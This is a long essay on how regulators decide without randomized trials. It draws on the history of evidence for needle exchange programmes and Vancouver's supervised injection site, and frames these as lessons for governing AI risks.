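# Governing AI risks when the decisive causal evidence cannot ethically be gathered: lessons from public health

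## Why some questions cannot be put to a trial, and what regulators use instead

Public-health regulators often have to decide whether a measure prevents deaths, does nothing, or adds to them. For a new drug, they usually expect the answer to come from a randomized trial, which assigns people or places to a measure by chance. For many other measures, nobody can run such a trial. Researchers could not ethically keep clean needles from a group of heroin users to count the HIV infections that followed, or infect volunteers with smallpox to see whether a drug cured it. Governments still made decisions, using other kinds of evidence. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) now face similar causal questions, such as whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon. Testing this directly would mean letting people try to build one.

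Many of the public-health examples concern harm reduction, which is policy that aims to lower the damage from a risky activity without requiring people to stop. An early example came in 1926, when a British government committee under the physician Humphry Rolleston accepted that doctors could go on prescribing morphine or heroin to some dependent patients who could not manage without it. The term spread in the 1980s, when HIV was passing between people who shared needles, and health workers in the Netherlands and around Liverpool put preventing infection ahead of enforcing abstinence. Opponents of such measures usually argue that making an activity safer draws more people into it or keeps them in it longer. A measure could do this and still make the activity safer for each person, so a regulator needs to know the net effect on harm.

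### What assignment by chance adds

A causal effect is the difference between what happened to a person who received a measure and what would have happened to the same person without it. No one can observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so investigators compare groups instead. According to *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020), this works only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that the unexposed group would have had the same risk as the exposed group if it had been exposed too.

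Groups that form by themselves seldom meet that condition. *Core GRADE 4*, a guide to rating medical evidence (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), describes several studies that found that the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with the amount of coffee people drank. The real cause was smoking. Smokers drank more coffee than other people, and the heaviest smokers drank the most. Epidemiologists call it confounding when a third factor affects both the exposure and the outcome and produces a misleading association between them.

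Confounding can exaggerate a measure's benefit or hide it. Pollack, Bouris and Cunningham (2023), in *Randomized Trials in Legal Epidemiology*, imagine a voluntary school programme against underage drinking. If the students who sign up already worry about alcohol, they will drink less than their classmates even if the programme does nothing. If staff recruit the students with the worst problems, those students may still drink more than their classmates afterwards, making an effective programme look useless. Drug services are prone to this second distortion because they tend to open where drug use is heaviest.

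Researchers can adjust statistically for differences they have measured, such as income or age, but not for those nobody recorded, which may include motivation or a supportive family. Assigning people to groups by lottery tends to balance both kinds of difference, because a lottery takes no account of either. The OECD working paper *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials* (Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as two groups that are almost identical before the trial starts, so that a later difference in outcomes reflects the programme. Some imbalance remains by luck, but it shrinks as the trial grows, and statisticians can calculate how large it is likely to be.

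The economist Robert LaLonde showed in 1986 what can happen without random assignment. He took data from a randomized job-training experiment and tried to recover its result with the usual non-experimental methods. Pollack and colleagues report that the resulting estimates were far from the experimental one, with margins of error too narrow to include it, so an analyst who had only the observational data would have been confident in a wrong answer.

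### What can rule a trial out

Some obstacles are ethical. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a serious harm that offers them nothing in return, which is why nobody has randomized teenagers to smoke. Withholding a protection is less clear-cut. Jacobzone and colleagues argue that a control group is not necessarily at a disadvantage while it is genuinely uncertain whether a programme works, and that skipping a feasible trial can also harm people, because a useless programme may run for decades. That seems right, but the argument weakens as evidence builds up. Once most specialists believe that a measure prevents a fatal infection, they can hardly assign people to go without it, even if politicians say that only a trial would persuade them.

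Several trial designs reduce the problem. Researchers can draw lots for places on a waiting list, randomize the order in which regions receive a programme, or open it to everyone and encourage a random subset to take part. But people on a waiting list can still be harmed while they wait.

Other obstacles are practical and would remain even if every participant agreed to take part. The plainest is that rare outcomes require very large trials. Researchers conventionally aim for a statistical power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. To detect a halving of risk with that power, a trial needs roughly 430 people in each group if the event normally happens to one person in ten during the study, and about 470,000 in each if it happens to one in ten thousand. Outcomes that take a long time to appear are also hard to study in a trial. Craig, Campbell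 and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health interventions*, give the example of raising the school-leaving age, where any effect on health may take many years to appear and education ministries are unlikely to delay the reform to wait for it.

Spillover is an effect on people outside the group that receives the measure. If half the drug users in a city get clean needles and fewer of them catch HIV, the other half will share needles with fewer infected people. The control group also benefits, so the trial understates the measure's effect. Researchers can randomize whole cities to avoid this, but then they are comparing perhaps twenty cities instead of thousands of people, which makes the trial much less likely to detect a real effect.

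A national law is also hard to test in a trial because it covers everyone on the same day, leaving nobody for comparison. Pollack and colleagues note that randomized trials of actual laws are rare, even where trials of the underlying intervention exist. Sometimes the barrier is legal, as in France, where rules requiring equal access for all meant that the constitution had to be amended in 2003 before public services could experiment. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* treats randomly assigning nursing homes to for-profit or public owners as neither ethical nor feasible.

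Irreversible harm can be both an ethical and a practical obstacle to a trial. The objection is ethical if the harm would fall on the participants. If it would fall on a whole population, there is also a practical objection, because a trial assumes that the experimenter can still choose the other option after seeing the results. Distinguishing the two obstacles helps in policy arguments, because more money, more time or a cleverer design can sometimes remove a practical obstacle but does much less to remove an ethical one. When a trial is ethically forbidden, regulators will not get its evidence by waiting.

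### Comparisons that nobody assigned

When researchers cannot decide who receives a measure, they look for cases where something else has decided it. Craig and colleagues define a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into groups with different levels of exposure. The classic case is the London cholera epidemic of 1854. The physician John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied heavily polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 among customers of a rival whose water was free of sewage.

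Modern versions mostly use one of a few designs, each of which estimates the counterfactual in a different way.

An *interrupted time series* needs data from only one place. Researchers record an outcome, such as overdose deaths per month, at regular intervals for a long period before and after a measure starts or stops. They project the earlier level and trend forward and compare the projection with what happened. They must assume that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. If the drug supply shifted in the same month, they could not separate its effect on deaths from the effect of the measure.

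*Difference-in-differences* adds a comparison place. Suppose overdose deaths in a city that adopts a measure fall from 50 to 40 per 100,000, while in a similar city without the measure they rise from 30 to 33. The estimated effect is (40 − 50) − (33 − 30), or 13 fewer deaths per 100,000. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the measure, death rates in both cities would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Jacobzone and colleagues point out that nobody can verify this directly, although similar movements in earlier years make it more believable.

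Researchers use the *synthetic control* method when no single place is similar enough to the one that adopted a measure to serve as a comparison. They construct a comparison from a weighted average of several places without the measure, perhaps half of one city, three tenths of another and a fifth of a third. They choose the weights so that the average closely tracks the outcome in the city with the measure during the years before it was adopted. They assume this match would have continued without the measure, which is wrong if a separate shock hits that city and not the others.

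Researchers disagree about how far to trust these designs. Vital City's *What Is ‘Gold Standard’ Evidence, Anyway?*, an opinion article about criminal-justice research, argues that the best of them equal randomized trials. It relies on an analysis that checked papers from 25 leading economics journals for a suspicious pile-up of results just past the conventional threshold for statistical significance, which is a sign of selective reporting. Difference-in-differences papers did no worse on this test than trials. But a scrupulous researcher can still compare two cities whose trends were never going to be parallel, and this test would not detect the mistake. LaLonde's exercise is more direct evidence on that problem, though it is forty years old and the methods have improved since.

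### How GRADE ranks the evidence

An evidence hierarchy ranks study designs by how much people trust them to show cause and effect, usually with randomized trials near the top. The most influential current version is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews*, over 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization.

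GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies starts at low, because the groups may differ in ways that statistical adjustment does not remove. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, if their results conflict without explanation, or if the estimates are imprecise. They also lower it if the evidence is indirect, for instance when it comes from a different population or from a surrogate outcome, a measurable stand-in for the outcome of interest. Finally, they lower it if they suspect that unfavourable studies were not published, which happens with trials too. Guyatt and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Of the 38 with positive results, 37 were published in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results,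 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive.

Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence. If a well-conducted body of studies finds that a measure at least doubles or halves a risk, they consider raising the rating by one level. If it multiplies the risk more than fivefold, or cuts it to less than a fifth, they consider raising the rating by two. They do so because a hidden confounder would have to be very powerful to produce an association that large. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which would justify raising the rating one level, from low to moderate. Reviewers can also raise the rating for a dose-response gradient, where more exposure brings more effect, unless they suspect confounding like that between coffee and smoking.

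Sometimes no comparison group is necessary. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, of whom 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel within 30 days. Perforation is known to be extremely rare in any given month without a colonoscopy, so a simple count gives high-certainty evidence of harm.

The rules for upgrading observational evidence suit large effects, which most public policies do not have. Smoking increases deaths from lung cancer about tenfold, enough to raise observational evidence from low to high certainty. On the figures available in the 1960s, it at most doubles deaths from coronary disease. Evidence of an effect that size would stay at low certainty unless a dose-response gradient raised it, even though smoking does cause coronary disease. The GRADE Public Health Group's *Challenges in applying the GRADE approach in public health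 guidelines* describes a related problem. Trials are often infeasible in public health, and designs such as the interrupted time series may support stronger conclusions than an ordinary observational study, but reviewers had not yet found examples that earned a moderate rating because of their design.

A "low" rating therefore describes how sure reviewers are about an estimate and does not mean that the measure fails. GRADE's developers do not treat it as a bar to action either. In the summary points that the health-information forum HIFA reproduced in *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE*, low-certainty evidence leads to a conditional recommendation, while high or moderate certainty typically supports a strong one.

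### Hill's nine viewpoints

An older approach does without levels. Austin Bradford Hill was a British statistician who pioneered the randomized clinical trial and then, with Richard Doll, established the link between smoking and lung cancer without one. In a 1965 address, *The Environment and Disease*, Hill asked when an observed association justifies a verdict of causation, and proposed nine things to consider:

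1. *Strength*: how large the association is. Early in the twentieth century chimney sweeps died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oils.
2. *Consistency*: whether different investigators find it in different places and by different methods. By 1964, 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies had linked smoking with lung cancer.
3. *Specificity*: whether the exposure goes with particular diseases and not with ill health in general. Among about a thousand nickel workers in South Wales, 16 died of lung cancer over ten years where one death was to be expected, while deaths from most other causes were near normal.
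4. *Temporality*: whether the exposure came before the disease.
5. *Biological gradient*: whether more exposure brings more disease. Lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking doctors a year, and 2.27 per 1,000 of those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day.
6. *Plausibility*: whether biology offers a mechanism. Hill was convinced that nobody could insist on this, because the biology of the day may be behind.
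7. *Coherence*: whether a causal reading would clash with established facts about the disease.
8. *Experiment*: whether the outcome changes when someone removes the exposure, for instance by reducing the dust in a workshop.
9. *Analogy*: whether a similar exposure has a known similar effect. After thalidomide, doctors would accept slighter evidence against another drug taken in pregnancy.

Hill rejected "hard-and-fast rules of evidence". He said that none of his nine viewpoints was decisive and that "none can be required as a *sine qua non*". He meant them to help people judge whether another explanation fitted the facts as well as cause and effect did. Later readers, including some who applied the viewpoints to needle exchange, often called them criteria. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (2005) notes the irony that Hill's paper became famous as a checklist, which it was never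 meant to be.

Shimonovich and colleagues compared Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints with newer methods of causal reasoning and found little use for coherence and analogy. They also think people overrate dose-response gradients, which confounding can easily produce. Instead of specificity, they suggest looking at an outcome that the exposure could not plausibly affect. If that outcome also differs between the exposed and unexposed groups, something other than the exposure is probably influencing the results.

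### How much evidence is enough

Hill ended his address by arguing that the strength of evidence people should demand depends on the consequences of being wrong, which rankings of evidence leave out. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, because a mistake would do little harm, and replace a suspect industrial oil on fair evidence. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they enjoyed.

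A short calculation makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability that a measure works, *B* its net benefit if it does, and *C* its cost if it does not, with both in the same units and inaction counted as zero. Acting is better than not acting when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the evidentiary threshold, which is how probable success must be before a decision-maker should act. If the benefit *B* is 9 and the cost *C* is 1, the threshold is 10%. A regulator who thinks the measure has a 15% chance of working should therefore adopt it, even though it will probably fail. If *B* is 1 and *C* is 9, the threshold is 90%.

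This simple version offers only two choices, to act or not. Doctors can also order a test. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for this choice. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and order the test only in between, where it is worth its risks. For a regulator, the equivalent of ordering a test is waiting for a study, and the value of waiting depends heavily on whether the measure is reversible.

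Spreading the same example over ten years shows how much. The measure produces a benefit of 0.9 a year if it works and a loss of 0.1 a year if it does not, and a study will show after one year whether it works.

| Situation | Choice | Threshold for acting now |
|---|---|---|
| No study is coming | Act or never act | 1 / (9 + 1) = 10% |
| The study will happen anyway; the measure is irreversible | Act now or wait a year | 1 / (0.9 + 1) = 53% |
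| The study will happen anyway; the regulator can withdraw the measure | Act now or wait a year | 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 10% |
| Only trying the measure can produce the evidence; the regulator can withdraw it | Try it for a year or never act | 0.1 / (9 + 0.1) = 1% |

In the second row, waiting forgoes only one year's benefit, while acting risks the full ten years of costs, so the regulator should hold off unless success is more likely than not. In the third row, a failed measure incurs only one year of costs, and the case for waiting disappears. The last row represents a pilot, where a one-year trial run risks 0.1 for a possible gain of 9, so it is worth running even if success is unlikely.

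These figures assume that a measure can be withdrawn completely and without loss, which is rarely true. A temporary measure gains staff and clients, closing it may itself do damage, and officials who promised to review the evidence may not want to act on it. If even a brief trial run does permanent harm, the one-year loss in the bottom row is no longer small, and the threshold rises.

A GRADE rating does not translate into a value of *p*, so someone must judge what that value is, and people who agree on it can still disagree about *B* and *C*. One official may count only the overdose deaths that a drug service prevents, while another also counts disorder on the street outside or the message that the service sends. People who disagree in this way often argue about whether the evidence is good enough, but more studies will not settle their disagreement.

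## Needle exchange: deciding from models and observation

Needle exchanges give people who inject drugs a sterile syringe for each used one they bring back. Amsterdam opened the first official exchange in 1984, after an outbreak of hepatitis B, and other cities copied it when they learned that shared needles also spread HIV. In the United States, many states banned handing out injecting equipment or selling it without a prescription. GAO's *Needle Exchange Programs* (1993), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, counted only 32 exchanges in the country at the end of 1992, 15 of them legal. One of the legal exchanges was in New Haven, Connecticut, where the state legislature had agreed to an experiment after a long debate. On 13 November 1990, a van started visiting the parts of the city where people bought and injected drugs.

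### Syringes with serial numbers

According to the New Haven Independent's *Pioneering Needle Exchange Keeps Saving Lives*, the Yale researchers Robert Heimer and Edward Kaplan decided against the obvious way to evaluate the van, which was to test its clients for HIV and test them again a year later. They expected the stigma of HIV to keep people from taking a test, and they thought the city was too small. The city was also too small for a randomized trial. If about 6 in 100 injectors caught HIV each year, a one-year trial would need nearly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third fall in that rate, but GAO put the number of injectors in the whole city at 2,300.

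So the researchers tested the syringes. Staff numbered every syringe and gave every client a code name so they could record who took each syringe, who returned it and how many days later. A new client with nothing to hand in got one syringe, and after that staff swapped one for one, up to five at a time. The returned syringes went to Yale, where a laboratory tested a sample for traces of HIV in the leftover blood.

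*Let the Needles Do the Talking!* (Kaplan and O'Keefe, 1993) used these records in a mathematical model that treats needles much as malaria models treat mosquitoes. An infected person contaminates a needle, and the needle infects the next person who uses it. Kaplan's lecture slides, *Operations Research and Public Health* (2010), argue that an exchange shortens the time each needle circulates, so fewer people use each needle, which should reduce the fraction of needles that are infected.

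A stripped-down version fits on one line. Let *D* be the average number of days a needle circulates before someone removes it, and *a* the daily rate at which clean needles become contaminated. Once the numbers settle, the fraction of needles that carry HIV is

*aD* / (1 + *aD*).

If *a* is 0.1, needles that circulate for 20 days will be infected 67% of the time, and needles that circulate for 5 days 33% of the time. The risk to an uninfected person is the number of shared injections, times this fraction, times the chance that an injection with an infected needle transmits the virus. So if the fraction falls by a third and nothing else changes, new infections also fall by a third. The full model had two linked equations, one for needles and one for people, and accounted for users who cleaned their needles with bleach.

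The National Research Council's *Preventing HIV Transmission* (1995), an expert panel's report on needle exchange, states that 67.5% of the syringes researchers collected on the street before the programme tested positive for HIV. Among those handed in at the van, the share was 63.9% in the first month and 40.6% within three months. The average time syringes spent in circulation fell from about a week early in the programme to about three days by September 1991.

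The two series soon diverged. Circulation times kept falling through 1991, while the infected share of needles levelled off and then rose to 48.5% by the end of the year. One likely reason is that clients who already have HIV contaminate a new needle with the first injection, however soon they return it, so faster exchange cannot push the infected share of needles much below the share of clients who are infected.

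### What the 33% assumed

Kaplan and O'Keefe estimated that the exchange had cut new HIV infections among its clients by 33% over a year. They calculated this from the measured fall in infected needles, not from observed infections among clients.

Kaplan made several assumptions that lowered his estimate of the programme's benefit. He assumed that clients shared, injected and bleached exactly as often as before, so that the whole effect came from faster circulation of syringes. He also ignored the clients who entered drug treatment through the van, about one in seven in the first months. Clients said that they shared 8.4% of the time, but someone other than the original recipient returned 31.6% of the tracked syringes, and Kaplan used the higher figure as the rate of sharing. The two outside modellers whom GAO hired said that the lower figure would have made the estimated benefit considerably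 larger, and they considered his 33% estimate a minimum.

The National Research Council panel was more cautious. If infected clients dropped out faster, or if newcomers were healthier, the infected share of syringes would fall even if the exchange prevented no infections. White clients were less likely to have HIV, and over the first seven months the non-white share of clients fell from 83% to 62%, while the infected share of syringes fell from 67.5% to 43%. But even if every infected syringe had come from a non-white client, that shift alone would have lowered the infected share only to about 50%. The timing did not fit either, because the infected share stopped falling after four months while the mix of clients kept changing.

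Kaplan and Heimer also tried a different model, which put the rate of new infections among clients at 1.63 per 100 a year. The panel took this as further support, but it is weak support. The margin of error ran from 0 to 7.2, which includes the rate of about 6 that the original estimates imply without any exchange.

The panel thought a decision could be made despite these gaps. It doubted that anyone would ever run a decisive trial, but called it "poor scientific judgment and bad public health policy" to conclude that the question was therefore unanswerable. It proposed checking a chain of conditions that had to hold if the exchange worked: that it had swapped enough needles, that it had reached a large part of the city's injectors (about half, in New Haven), that needles came back sooner, and that no rival explanation fitted the evidence as well.

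Connecticut's legislators had already acted on the 33% estimate. They continued the funding, extended exchanges to Bridgeport and Hartford, and from July 1992 let people buy and carry up to ten syringes without a prescription. The van's monthly volume then fell from about 4,000 syringes to little more than half that. The New Haven program was a pilot that the state could have ended after a bad year, and it was unusually well documented. *Three Years of Needle Exchange in New Haven* (Heimer, Kaplan and colleagues, 1994) reports baseline surveys from 1,496 clients by mid-1993.

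### Higher infection rates in Montreal and Vancouver

Two Canadian studies soon suggested the opposite, and they had tested people, which the New Haven team had not. Bruneau and colleagues (1997), in *High-rates of HIV-infection among injection-drug users participating in needle exchange programs*, followed injectors in Montreal who did not have HIV at the start. They estimated the cumulative probability of infection at 33% for those who used the city's exchanges and 13% for those who did not. The gap remained after they adjusted for the risk factors they had recorded.

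*Needle exchange is not enough* (Strathdee and colleagues, 1997) reported more than 18 new HIV infections per 100 injectors a year in Vancouver, one of the highest rates in the developed world. The city had opened its needle exchange in 1988 and was handing out over 2 million needles a year. Opponents of needle exchange cited the study, but its finding was narrower than many of them supposed. As the HIV Legal Network's *Needle Exchange Programs and the HIV Outbreak among Injection Drug Users* points out, the study compared people who went to the exchange every week with people who went less often. Nearly everyone in the study had used the exchange at some point, so it could show little about what Vancouver would have looked like without one.

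Defenders of exchanges answered with a selection argument. People who inject many times a day, live in cheap hotels or sell sex need the most needles, so they visit exchanges most often, and they would be at high risk of HIV wherever they got their needles. This confounding can make a useful drug service look useless or harmful. Because defenders could use the same argument to dismiss any unwelcome result, it needed to be tested.

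Martin Schechter and colleagues tested whether a needle exchange in Vancouver had spread HIV. They calculated that the risk factors frequent visitors had at the outset would alone produce 48 infections in that group, and 47 occurred. They also checked the most plausible way an exchange could do harm, by introducing injectors to new people to share needles with. CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, reported that only 1 of 498 participants had met a new sharing partner there. The results made it much less likely that the exchange had spread HIV, but they provided no evidence that frequent visits protected anyone.

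Hankins (1997), a Montreal epidemiologist, warned in an editorial that exchanges may do less for people who inject cocaine, whose numbers were rising. Cocaine wears off quickly and some users inject it many times a day, so a few clean needles do not last long. If so, the remedy is to supply more needles rather than close the exchanges. According to *Needles tradein failing*, a press report that the Media Awareness Project reposted, Julie Bruneau said that her results did not mean the exchanges should close, and an editorial alongside her paper called for more of them.

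Comparing users with non-users was also a problem, because a person who never visits an exchange may be buying sterile syringes at a pharmacy. WHO's *Effectiveness of sterile needle and syringe programming in reducing HIV/AIDS* (2004) describes a re-examination of 42 studies that took this into account. Thirteen of the studies that had found no benefit, or had found harm, compared users with non-users, and all thirteen came from places where pharmacies could legally sell syringes to injectors. Where pharmacies could not, 23 of 24 studies favoured exchanges.

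### Comparing cities and counting viewpoints

Other researchers avoided the selection problem by comparing whole cities. In a study of 81 cities, the share of injectors with HIV rose by an average of 5.9% a year in the 52 cities without exchanges and fell by 5.8% a year in the 29 with them. In a later analysis of 103 cities for the Australian government, the share rose by 8.1% a year in the 67 cities without exchanges and fell by 18.6% a year in the 36 with them.

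These contrasts are large, but a city that opens an exchange early probably also offers more methadone treatment and more HIV education. Prevalence is also an awkward measure because it falls when infected people die, and a rise from 1% to 2% counts as a 100% increase. The comparison assumes that the two sets of cities would have followed parallel trends without exchanges, which is hard to believe of places at such different stages of an epidemic.

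Alex Wodak and Annie Cooney, who wrote the WHO review, put all this evidence through Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints. They judged that it met six, and *Do needle syringe programs reduce HIV infection among injecting drug users* (2006), the journal version, repeats the count. The three it did not meet were:

- *specificity*, because exchanges also bring people into drug treatment and prevent other infections;
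- *biological gradient*, because few researchers had looked at whether more exchange meets with fewer infections;
- *experiment*, because nobody had randomized injectors to go without clean syringes.

The score of six is less informative than it seems. Hill refused to make any of his viewpoints a requirement, and needle exchange failed on specificity mostly because it had extra benefits, which is hardly a reason for doubt. The verdict on experiment also looks too strict. Hill did not ask for a randomized trial, and the review describes an experiment in his sense. When the exchange in Windham, Connecticut, closed, syringe sharing among its former clients more than doubled.

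A more serious criticism concerns the evidence behind the six ticks. Of the 11 studies in the WHO review that measured HIV itself, 6 found that exchanges protected people, 3 found more HIV among people who used them and 2 found no effect. Wodak and Cooney nevertheless called the evidence that clean equipment substantially reduces HIV "compelling". In *Evidence for the effectiveness of sterile injecting equipment provision*, Palmateer, Kimber and colleagues (2010) re-examined this and other reviews and suspected that the reviewers had been influenced by the much stronger evidence on risky behaviour. Of 43 studies that asked injectors about behaviour such as sharing, 39 favoured exchanges. On HIV infection, most of the favourable results came from weak designs, such as comparisons of cities, while studies that followed individuals had conflicting results. Palmateer and colleagues rated the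 evidence on risky behaviour "sufficient", on HIV "tentative" and on hepatitis C "insufficient". The Institute of Medicine, which had taken part in the 1995 panel, had similarly called the evidence on HIV "modest" in 2006.

Reported sharing is a surrogate outcome, and clients may tell an interviewer what they think the programme's staff want to hear. Still, given the biology of HIV transmission, sharing is very unlikely to fall a long way without transmission falling too. The size of the effect remains uncertain. A 2014 meta-analysis by Esther Aspinall and colleagues estimated a 34% reduction in HIV, close to Kaplan's figure, but the margin of error just included no effect.

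The dispute made little difference to health agencies' advice. *The evidence statements* from NICE, which writes health guidance for England, records that good reviews disagreed about the effect of exchanges on HIV but agreed about their effect on needle sharing. NICE recommended exchanges anyway, because they cost little compared with treating HIV. One analysis in the WHO review estimated that New York's exchanges spent about $21,000 for each infection they prevented, and another put the lifetime cost of treating an infection at $56,000 or more. On those figures, the exchanges would pay for themselves even if they prevented only 40% of the infections the analysts credited them with preventing.

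### The trial in Anchorage

In the late 1990s Dennis Fisher and colleagues did run a randomized trial, assigning some 600 people who injected drugs in Anchorage, Alaska, either to a needle exchange or to training in how to buy syringes at a pharmacy. When the plan became public in 1996, the consumer group Public Citizen called it unethical because the researchers would steer half the participants away from a service that the evidence already supported. The researchers replied that Alaskan pharmacies could sell syringes without a prescription, so nobody in the control group would lack a legal source of clean ones.

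That defence has some force, but it limited what the trial could find. If both groups can get sterile syringes, comparing them reveals little about the syringes' effect. HIV was also too rare among injectors in Anchorage for a trial of 600 people to detect an effect on it, so Fisher's main outcome was how often people injected. Both groups injected less over time, with no significant difference between them. This is good evidence against the claim that exchanges increase drug use, at least among people who already inject, but it doesn't show whether exchanges affect the spread of HIV.

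### The federal ban and Scott County

The effect of needle exchanges on drug use mattered so much because federal funding partly depended on it. Starting in 1988, Congress passed a series of laws that barred exchanges from receiving federal health money. Several of these laws allowed the ban to be lifted if the Surgeon General (in some years the President) determined that exchanges prevented the spread of HIV and did not encourage illegal drug use. Congress did not specify how much proof that determination required.

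The second condition was harder to meet because officials had to show that something was not happening. GAO found strong evidence in five projects that clients did not inject more, but none on whether exchanges drew in people who had never injected. The National Research Council panel looked for indirect signs, reasoning that if exchanges recruited beginners, the average age of injectors should fall. In San Francisco it rose from 36 to 42 between 1986 and 1992, and the share of injectors who had recently started fell from 3% to 1%.

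In April 1998 the Health Secretary, Donna Shalala, announced that both conditions had been met. She said that science had "proven" that exchanges could reduce HIV transmission "without losing ground in the battle against illegal drugs", according to the statement reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs*. The Clinton administration kept the ban anyway. The Canadian results were known in Washington by then, and the magazine POZ reports that opponents used the Vancouver study successfully in Congress. The WHO review cites an estimate that the United States would have prevented between 4,394 and 9,666 infections if it had opened exchanges early in the epidemic. The higher figure is based on the assumption that the whole country would have matched New Haven's 33%.

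Congress lifted the ban in 2009 and restored it two years later. Rural Scott County, Indiana, which had recorded five HIV infections in a decade, later had an outbreak. Health officials diagnosed 181 infections there between November 2014 and November 2015, mostly among people who had injected the painkiller oxymorphone. Indiana did not allow needle exchanges, and its governor, Mike Pence, opposed them. On 26 March 2015 he declared an emergency and permitted a temporary exchange, and in May he signed a law that let other counties apply for their own.

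New infections then fell steeply, but the exchange arrived together with mass testing and antiretroviral treatment, which also stops people passing HIV on, so nobody can say how much the exchange contributed. Gregg Gonsalves and Forrest Crawford modelled the outbreak in 2018 and estimated that a response at the start of 2013 would have held it to 56 infections or fewer. They modelled the same pace of case-finding from an earlier date, so their estimate is about the whole response, although many people read it as the effect of not having an exchange.

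Congress loosened the ban at the end of 2015. Federal money could now pay for an exchange's staff and vans, though not its needles, in places that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention judged to be at risk of an outbreak. But in 2021 Scott County's commissioners voted two to one to close the county's exchange, against the advice of health officials. One commissioner said that he would not buy whiskey for an alcoholic, an objection that data on HIV would not have addressed.

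In July 2025 President Trump ordered the federal agency for addiction services to stop its discretionary grants from funding "harm reduction" efforts that "only facilitate illegal drug use". The agency told its grantees that they could still buy overdose antidotes and drug-testing strips, but not syringes. At the start of 2026 the rule that Congress had made after Scott County was still in force, so an exchange could use federal money to pay the staff who hand out needles, but not to buy the needles.

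## Vancouver's supervised injection site: permission on condition of evaluation

Needle exchange had not stopped the spread of HIV in Vancouver, and it could not treat overdoses. Overdose deaths in the city rose from 16 in 1987 to 200 in 1993, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Attorney General) v. PHS Community Services Society* (2011), the ruling that eventually settled what the city was allowed to do about them. The city responded with Insite, North America's first government-approved supervised consumption site, where people take drugs they have brought with them while staff stand by to treat an overdose. It opened in September 2003 in the Downtown Eastside, a few very poor blocks where about 4,600 people injected drugs.

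Insite had 12 injection booths and was open 18 hours a day. Clients told staff which drug they were about to inject and received clean equipment. Nurses watched, gave oxygen or the antidote naloxone to anyone who overdosed, and referred people to detoxification and other services.

### A research exemption from drug law

Without special permission, clients who carried heroin into the site would have been committing an offence, and staff who knowingly let them in might have been committing one too. Section 56 of Canada's Controlled Drugs and Substances Act lets the federal health minister grant exemptions that are "necessary for a medical or scientific purpose" or otherwise in the public interest. Vancouver Coastal Health, the regional health authority, applied for one in May 2003. On 12 September the government granted a three-year exemption, describing the site as a pilot research project.

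*Methodology for evaluating Insite* (Wood, Kerr and colleagues, 2004) explains that the government allowed the site on condition that its health and social effects were rigorously and scientifically evaluated. The evidence from Europe was limited, partly because health agencies there had often not paid for thorough evaluations, so trying supervised injection was a reasonable way to get better evidence. Health Canada (2003), the federal health department, offered up to $1.5 million over four years for the evaluation.

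The health authority ran the site with a local non-profit, the Portland Hotel Society. The British Columbia Centre for Excellence in HIV/AIDS won the contract to evaluate it after a call for proposals, according to *Amazing grace*, an article about the site's later struggle to stay open. This separated the evaluators from the operators, though not completely, because the contract was with the health authority.

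### Why the evaluators did not randomize

Wood and colleagues thought it would be unethical to admit only people who agreed to take part in research, so they let anyone use the site and made the studies optional. A randomized trial would have gone further by turning some people away at random, and many of them would have injected in an alley instead.

A trial would also have been too small to settle whether the site prevented deaths. According to figures available in 2008, about one in a hundred of the neighbourhood's injectors died of an overdose each year. A one-year trial would have needed about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of that risk. In total, that is roughly twice the number of injectors in the neighbourhood.

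The evaluators used cohorts, groups of people whom researchers follow over time. They recruited one cohort from Insite's clients by visiting at randomly chosen hours and inviting everyone they found there. By September 2004 it had over 900 members, who answered questionnaires, gave blood samples and let the researchers consult their health records. An older cohort of injectors from the surrounding community allowed comparisons between people who used the site and people who did not. Random recruitment made the first cohort representative of Insite's clients, but it did not make those clients comparable with other injectors. The evaluators knew of this problem from the city's needle-exchange studies, where the people at highest risk had visited most often.

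For six weeks before the site opened and twelve weeks after, an observer also walked a fixed route at fixed times and counted people injecting in public, discarded syringes and other litter. All three counts fell. This method was more objective than asking clients about their habits, but six weeks is a short baseline, and the weather or the police could also have driven people indoors.

### The 2008 expert committee

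The three-year exemption was due to expire in September 2006, a few months after a Conservative government took office. The health authority asked for another three and a half years so that the evaluators could finish. Tony Clement, the new health minister, extended the exemption only to the end of 2007, and later to June 2008. He said he needed more research on prevention, treatment and crime, but his department stopped funding the existing evaluation, which continued with money from other sources.

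Health Canada set up a committee of five experts to commission new studies and review the existing ones. The committee recommended three research proposals, but one of the research teams rejected the contract terms, according to Health Canada. The committee's findings appeared in March 2008 in Health Canada's *Vancouver's INSITE Service and Other Supervised Injection Sites*.

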